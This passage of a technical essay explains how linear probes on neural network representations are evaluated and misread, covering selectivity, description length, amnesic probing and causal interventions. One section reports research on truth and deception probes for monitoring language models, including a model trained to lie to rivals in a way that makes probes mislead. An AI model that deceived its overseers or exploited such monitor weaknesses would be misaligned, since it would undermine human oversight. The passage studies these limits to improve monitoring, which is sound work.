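On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, with a selectivity of −2.6. These vectors are exactly invariant, since every token of a word type has the same one. They identify the word perfectly but don't distinguish "run" as a noun from "run" as a verb. Description length was still much shorter for the real tags. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random tags eight times, while description length was shorter for the real tags every time.

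Description length also made the benefit of training easier to see. In a related experiment, ELMo's first layer scored 97.8% with a description length of 192 kilobits, while a version with random layers above the trained word vectors scored 95.7% with 294 kilobits. A second kind of code, which directly includes the probe's weights in the description length, gave similar results. It also removed unnecessary units from the probe. On the word vectors, it left hidden layers of 33 and 49 units for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

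Using description length doesn't fully avoid the conflict with the dimension condition. Even with a perfect encoder, nobody can predict a class's random label before seeing an example of that class, so K random two-way labels take at least K bits on average to encode. Real labels take fewer bits only if the probe can predict the labels of new classes from those of familiar ones. It can't do this with the encoder that has a separate coordinate for each object, so "has a handle" gets no shorter a code than a random grouping, although a linear probe solves both perfectly once it has seen every object. A shorter code for the real labels is therefore evidence that they follow the encoder's arrangement of the classes, not that the encoder supports every grouping.

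Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that the ranking of two representations can depend on the amount of data. In their example, each input is a string of bits, and the label is whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd. One representation is a sometimes incorrect copy of the label. The other is the raw string, from which a suitable probe can work out the exact secret positions after enough examples.

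Suppose the copy is wrong 10% of the time and the string has 100 bits. With the copy, each label takes about 0.47 bits to encode, however many examples there are. With the raw string, the first 100 or so labels take 1 bit each and the rest take almost none. The copy therefore gives the shorter code up to about 213 examples, after which the raw string does.

The copy's code also keeps growing as the tester adds data, so its length depends on the size of the dataset as well as on the representation. Whitney and colleagues suggest first deciding what loss counts as solving the task. The tester can then report how many examples a probe needs to reach that loss, or add up only the loss above it.

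### Plotting accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue that no single probe gives a fair comparison. They train many probes of different complexity on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. They then compare the representations' frontiers, or the areas under them.

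For linear probes, they measured complexity by the rank of the weight matrix W or the sum of its singular values. For MLPs, they shuffled the labels of individual tokens and used the probe's training accuracy to measure how well it could memorise them.

On part-of-speech tagging, the simplest probes did best with a one-hot code, which identifies only the token's word type. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot codes and fastText's fixed word vectors outperformed BERT at every level of probe complexity, as measured by singular values. Pimentel and colleagues attribute these results to the task. Looking up each word's tag in the training data gives 86% accuracy in English, so a probe gains little from context.

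"Pareto Probing" recommends harder tasks, such as working out the full grammatical structure of a sentence. On that task in English, the area under the frontier of accuracy against probe complexity was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot codes. BERT also scored highest in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but fastText scored slightly higher than BERT in Marathi.

Pimentel and colleagues also criticise codes that count the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, because that number depends on which weights the tester assumes in advance to be likely. A tester can choose that assumption to favour almost any probe.

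Their own memorisation measure has a similar weakness, because it depends on the encoder as well as on the probe. Suppose an encoder gives all four views of an object the same representation, and the tester labels each of the 40 photographs by coin flip. Any probe must then give an object's four views the same label, so the best it can do is choose the label that most of them have. Averaged over the coin flips, its accuracy can't exceed 69%, however powerful the probe is. With an encoder that represents the views differently, the same probe might reach 100% and appear more complex. The plot therefore favours invariant encoders regardless of how well they do on the real task. For linear probes, the rank of W avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how well the probe can memorise labels for a particular encoder's outputs.

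## What a high or a low probe score shows

A linear probe can fail on a grouping of the ten objects for at least five reasons, only one of which is that the encoder has lost the distinction between objects. A probe can also succeed by reading information the rest of the network never uses. The score alone can't show why a probe failed or whether the network uses the information a successful probe read, but a few further tests can narrow down the possibilities.

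### Finding out why a linear probe failed

| Cause | Follow-up test | Result that points to this cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two classes share a representation | Measure distances between representations in opposite groups, and train the most powerful probe the data allow on the closest pair of classes | Some distances are zero, or the powerful probe can't tell the pair apart |
| There were too few labels | Run the linear program for a flat boundary on every stored view, then retrain the probe with twice as many labels | A boundary exists, and accuracy on new inputs keeps rising |
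| The views of a class are spread out | Run the linear program on one view of each class | A boundary exists for single views but not for all views together |
| This grouping needs more dimensions | Run the linear program on random groupings of the same single views | Most random groupings fail too |
| The classes have a nonlinear arrangement | Run the same random groupings, then try polynomial probes of increasing degree | Most random groupings succeed, this one fails, and a low-degree polynomial solves it |

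The tests work best in this order because each assumes the tester has ruled out the causes above it. For example, if an upside-down 6 has the same representation as an upright 9, a boundary may exist for the upright digits but not for all views. A tester who skipped the first test would wrongly blame spread-out views.

When a representation has many dimensions, the test for too few labels may mislead, because a flat boundary may exist for any labelling of the stored photographs. The tester should rely on whether accuracy rises with more labels, unless the stored photographs cover every view that matters or there are far more than twice as many photographs as dimensions.

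Too few dimensions and a nonlinear arrangement are overlapping explanations for a probe's failure, since adding dimensions could fix either problem. The random groupings show how general the failure is. On the circle, a linear probe fails on most groupings, so its failure on the odd-even split is part of a general shortage of dimensions. If a linear probe fails only on the grouping the tester cares about, as can happen in eight dimensions, the arrangement is the more useful explanation.

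When a feature is arranged nonlinearly, a linear probe may still work with a different label, as with the Othello pieces. The arrangement may also reflect how the network stores a quantity. One of Lee and colleagues' examples is a recurrent network that represents a word's position in concentric layers, like an onion. A flat boundary can't separate a layer from one that surrounds it, but a quadratic probe can, because it can compute the squared distance from the centre.

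### What failure on one task leaves open

If the linear program fails on a complete set of views, no linear probe solves that grouping. The encoder is then not population-optimal for linear probes, because population optimality must hold for every task.

A successful probe shows that the information is there, since anyone can run it on new inputs. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent. It shows at most that no probe in the same family can recover it, and even that doesn't follow if training may have missed a probe that works. On the circle, for example, linear probes fail on the odd-even split although the encoder keeps all ten objects distinct.

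To show that information is absent, a tester needs to find two inputs with different labels but the same representation. Without such a pair, the failure of increasingly powerful probes, each trained on ample data, makes absence more plausible but doesn't prove it.

### What success on one task leaves open

A linear probe needs only one suitable direction to solve one grouping. Suppose an encoder outputs a single number, +1 for objects with a handle and −1 for all others. A linear probe on this output detects handles with 100% accuracy in every orientation, but it can't solve any of the other 510 groupings. The encoder gives the mug and the teapot the same number, so it has discarded most of what the other tasks require.

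Success on several tasks can together show that the representation contains the answer to every invariant task. This holds if the solved groupings give each object a different list of labels, because that list is then a maximal invariant. On the circle, the five groupings that cut it into two halves meet this condition. Linear probes solve all five but fail on most of the other groupings. The tester can therefore prove from five high scores that all the information is present, but not that a linear probe can read every answer.

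Familiar views are a separate problem. Suppose an encoder gives each photograph three numbers (x, y, t). A quarter-turn changes (x, y) to (−y, x) and leaves t alone. The upright mug is at (1, 0, 0.1) and the upright key at (−1, 0, −0.1). If the tester trains on upright photographs and quarter-turns, the probe with the widest margin has a score proportional to

x + y + 0.2t.

The probe classifies both objects correctly in those two orientations, and will do so for any number of new photographs in them. It gets both objects wrong in the other two orientations. For example, the upside-down mug is at (−1, 0, 0.1) and scores −0.98, so the probe classifies it as a key. A probe using t alone would classify both objects correctly in all four orientations.

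The perfect score on familiar orientations therefore did not predict the failure. The zero on unfamiliar orientations is equally misleading if the tester uses it to judge the encoder, because it shows only that this particular probe does not transfer. Training a second probe on all four orientations would test whether a single linear probe can work for every view.

### Truth probes on unfamiliar statements

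The same two questions arise with language models. Researchers train linear probes on a model's internal vectors to tell true statements from false ones, or honest answers from deceptive ones, partly because they hope to monitor models in use. If a tester treats rewordings of a statement as equivalent, classifying statements as true or false is an invariant task, and a useful truth probe has to work on wordings it wasn't trained on.

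Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements with typos, unusual word order, or translation into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered set and tested them on statements altered in the same way, so a mismatch between training and test data can't explain a low score. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 at chance. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on simple statements, linear probes and three-layer networks both started at 0.96 or higher. Their scores fell as typos and odd word order made the statements less like ordinary text, and the trend held across four model families.

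The researchers conclude that the representations themselves depend on superficial resemblance to the training text. The evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that truth becomes harder to read from them. Heavy typos can also garble the fact in a sentence so that no representation could preserve it. Even constant scores wouldn't have shown invariance, because the researchers trained a separate probe for each kind of alteration, and invariance requires one probe that works on every version.

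Negation, by contrast, flips the truth of a statement, so the negated version belongs in a different class. Earlier work had found that probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones. When Haller and colleagues trained three-layer probes on negated statements, the probes did about as well as on the originals, so the earlier failures were due to the probes used.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show that a probe can score even lower when the information is perfectly readable. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained to read the bit from ally trials alone has an ambiguous task, because the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same on those trials. They are always opposite on rival trials, so a probe that tracks the answer the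 model should give will rank every rival trial backwards.

This happened in Gemma-2-9B after training that rewarded it for lying to rivals. A probe trained only on ally trials scored an AUC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same vectors. Even the score of 0.006 is a sign that the vectors contain information about the truth, since reversing the probe's output would give 0.994. That score alone therefore doesn't show that the model learned to hide the truth from its own representations.

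The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from resolving the ambiguity. The bit also appeared in the prompt, so the probe may have read a retained copy of it. The experiment does establish that the bit remained linearly readable throughout.

Testing only on familiar trials couldn't have revealed the problem. Jayabahu instructed a Llama model to deceive rivals and tested two probes on it. One probe was trained on ally trials under that instruction, the other on ally trials under a different instruction. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

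A single probe may also have to cover several things that share a name. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the best universal deception probe improved AUC by 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit, because they matched the probes after seeing the results. On synthetic data, knowing the type in advance seemed to be enough to reach the upper limit.

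Restricting a probe to fewer directions can help it transfer to new datasets. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), researchers prompted a model to adopt different personas and found the main directions along which its vectors varied. Probes for deception and sycophancy that used only those directions transferred better between datasets than probes that used the full vectors. With fewer directions available, a probe has fewer ways to fit quirks of its training set.

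Transfer tests on true and false statements can't show how a probe trained with only those two labels handles statements that are neither, for instance because they concern invented things. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two-label probes often classified such statements as true or false with high confidence. The probe's boundary places every statement on one side or the other, so a confident "true" for one of these statements isn't evidence that the model treats it as true.

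### Information that training did not require

Whether information is present is a separate question from whether the network uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training encoders on a task for which a chosen property was useless.

The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. So that tense couldn't help distinguish the answers, the researchers kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 training pairs. They made similar sets with only singular subjects or only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on equally large random samples in which the property varied.

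They then probed all the encoders with sentences in which the property varied. The ranges below cover four encoder designs, and chance is 50%.

| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training | Probe accuracy, property constant in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tense of the main verb | 80.4–82.9% | 78.4–82.8% |
| Singular or plural subject | 76.6–81.5% | 75.7–79.5% |
| Singular or plural object | 72.7–76.1% | 72.4–75.5% |

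For any one design, making the property useless for the training task lowered the probe's score by at most 2.6 points. The probe had one hidden layer, so these figures show how well a small network, rather than a linear probe, can read the property. But they are clear evidence that a high score does not imply that the training task required the property.

Much of the information about tense came from the encoders' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 64%. This was still above chance, and still about the same whether or not tense had varied in training. This makes sense, because training on sentences with a constant tense doesn't push an encoder either to learn tense or to erase it.

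They found the same thing in an artificial task with strings of letters. The encoder had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the c with accuracy well above chance, although the c had nothing to do with the answer. Smaller encoders did the main task equally well but kept less information about the c, so spare capacity seems to be part of the explanation.

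### Removing a property and watching the output

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly. They removed a property from BERT's representations and measured how well the model could still predict words:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier reads. For a single weight vector w, this replaces each representation z with z − (w·z / w·w)w.
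3. Repeat with new classifiers until none beats a constant guess by more than one percentage point.
4. Pass the altered representations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

Removing directions can hurt BERT's predictions even if those directions don't matter for the property, so the researchers also removed an equal number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. Accuracy was this high because the input in this version of the test included the word to be predicted.

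| Property | Linear probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
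| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing the boundary information did not hurt performance. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points, compared with about four for removing random directions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only 0.09. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a readable property need not matter to the output at that point in the network.

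The result also depends on the task. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while random removal lowered it by 0.4. So the claim "BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries" would be too broad.

The grammatical role row is the least convincing because the method removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional representations, leaving almost nothing. Elazar and colleagues also gave the network the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained the prediction layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical role, so the removal had evidently destroyed other information too.

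### Why removal can mislead

Removing even one direction can damage unrelated information, because the classifier used to find that direction may rely on features that merely correlate with the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the property's own features are enough to predict it perfectly.

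A small example shows how. Let each representation be (x, y), where the sign of x gives the property and the sign of y gives the answer to the network's own task. The network uses only y. The data are four points:

(1, 1), (−1, −1), (3, −1), (−3, 1).

The sign of x alone perfectly separates the points by the property, with a margin of 1. But a boundary perpendicular to (1, 1) also separates them, with a margin of about 1.4, so a widest-margin classifier chooses that boundary. Removing the direction (1, 1) moves the first two points to (0, 0), where the representation no longer determines the correct answer. The network's performance falls, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that it used the property. A second round removes the one remaining direction, which moves all four points to (0, 0).

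Kumar and colleagues found the same kind of damage in experiments on four datasets. The damage was greater when the property was more strongly correlated with the task, and in the worst cases the task classifier did no better than chance.

Better removal methods reduce the damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average of all other classes to the average of that class. LEACE provably removes all linearly readable information about the property. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after removal, with the accuracy after removing an equal number of random directions in parentheses.

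| Method | Grammatical role | Part of speech, 45 types | Part of speech, 12 types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original method, repeated | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

In the repeat of the original method, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results give no evidence that the model uses either property. With the gentler methods, targeted removal always did more harm than random removal. Grammatical role seems to matter for word prediction, but removing it lowers performance by about 7 to 15 points. The original estimate of 87 points came mostly from damage to other information.

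The opposite error is also possible, because all of these methods remove only the information a linear classifier can use, and later layers may recover the property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about 12 parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. If removal at an early layer leaves the output unchanged, the network may still be using the property in a form the method didn't remove.

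### Changing a property instead of removing it

An alternative is to replace the property's value with another. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT must choose between "locks" and "lock". They used separately trained probes to score how completely each method changed the subject's number (singular or plural) and how well it preserved the number of the distracting noun. They call the second score selectivity, but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name.

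In the last layer, the two removal methods scored only about 0.3 out of 1 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. A linear method that pushes the representation to the other side of the boundary scored 1.00 and 0.72, and after this change BERT chose the wrong verb form almost every time. This is much stronger evidence that BERT uses the information than a probe's accuracy is. But no method was reliable in every layer, and nonlinear changes worked better in the first nine of the twelve layers.

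The low completeness scores may somewhat understate how well removal works. The subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, so the scoring probes were never trained on representations like those that removal produces. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be unreliable on such representations. The network's later layers also receive these unfamiliar inputs, which is another reason to prefer changes that correspond to a possible sentence.

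The direction a probe finds may also differ from the one that changes behaviour most. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared directions from logistic regression with directions from the difference between class averages in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, logistic regression detected the behaviour better, but adding the difference of averages to the model's vectors changed its behaviour more. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), the pattern reversed. The best layer for changing behaviour could also come well before the best layer for detecting it. A probe that detects a behaviour well therefore may not have found the mechanism behind it, and a poor result from steering along the probe's direction doesn't show that the model doesn't use the property.

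### When probes find more than prompts

Researchers can also compare what a model represents with what it does by prompting it to do the same task as the probe. In *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*, Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) gave three language models sequences of measurements, such as a day's electricity use or the movements of a phone, and asked them to choose a category for each. They also trained linear probes on the models' vectors for the same prompts. The scores are F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every category equal weight, averaged over six datasets.

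| Model | Prompt | Linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Mistral | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Qwen | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The prompted answers were no better than random guessing. The researchers conclude from the large gap between probes and prompting that prompting underestimates what the models represent. But a linear probe on a copy of the Llama model with random weights scored 0.58, so only 0.03 of Llama's 0.61 is evidence that training helped. The comparison with prompting was also uneven, because the probes learned from labelled examples (almost 35,000 in the largest dataset) and the prompts in the main test contained none. In a smaller test, adding two examples per category to the prompts didn't help.

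Probes on trained Llama did slightly worse than probes on the random copy when the measurements appeared as digits, but much better when they appeared as a plotted image, scoring close to 0.7 against 0.17. The gap on images is weaker evidence for training than it seems, because on every dataset the random copy only matched the score of always guessing the most common category. Its vectors probably carried almost no information from the image to the probe, so it was an easy baseline to beat. A linear probe on the pixels of the plot would be a harder one.

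The study therefore supports the claim that the models' vectors contain category information that these prompts did not elicit. It doesn't show that the models understand time series. Schumacher and colleagues also make this point, and suggest that the probes may rely on simple cues such as the range of the values or a steady trend. The study also doesn't show that a better prompt would work, because the layers between the probed vector and the answer may be unable to use the information the probe detects.

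### Wording a claim

Most overstatements come from the choice of verb. "Encodes" suggests that the encoder computed the property, "knows" suggests that it would give the answer if asked, and "uses" is a causal claim. Describing the test and its result is safer. The figures in these examples are invented, except those about the circle.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
| --- | --- |
| A high score on one task, with a control | "A linear probe with a bias detected handles in new photographs of these ten objects with 97% accuracy, against 81% for the same probe on pixels." |
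| A boundary for every grouping of a complete set of views | "For these ten objects in these four orientations, linear probes with a bias can solve all 511 groupings." |
| No boundary for one grouping | "No linear probe with a bias can separate odd from even positions on this circle. A polynomial probe of degree 5 can." |
| A high score on familiar data and a low one on new data | "The probe scored 0.98 on factual statements like those in its training set and 0.61 on translated ones. A probe trained on both scored 0.94 on the translations." |
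| A drop in performance after removal | "Removing what a linear probe could read about tense in layer 8 lowered word prediction from 57% to 49%. Removing as many random directions lowered it to 56%." |

The last example is still not a claim that the network uses tense. To support that claim, the tester should also change past to present in the representation and check that the network's output changes to match the new tense while unrelated outputs stay the same. If so, the tester can claim that the network's word predictions depend on its representation of tense at that layer, for the kinds of sentence tested.
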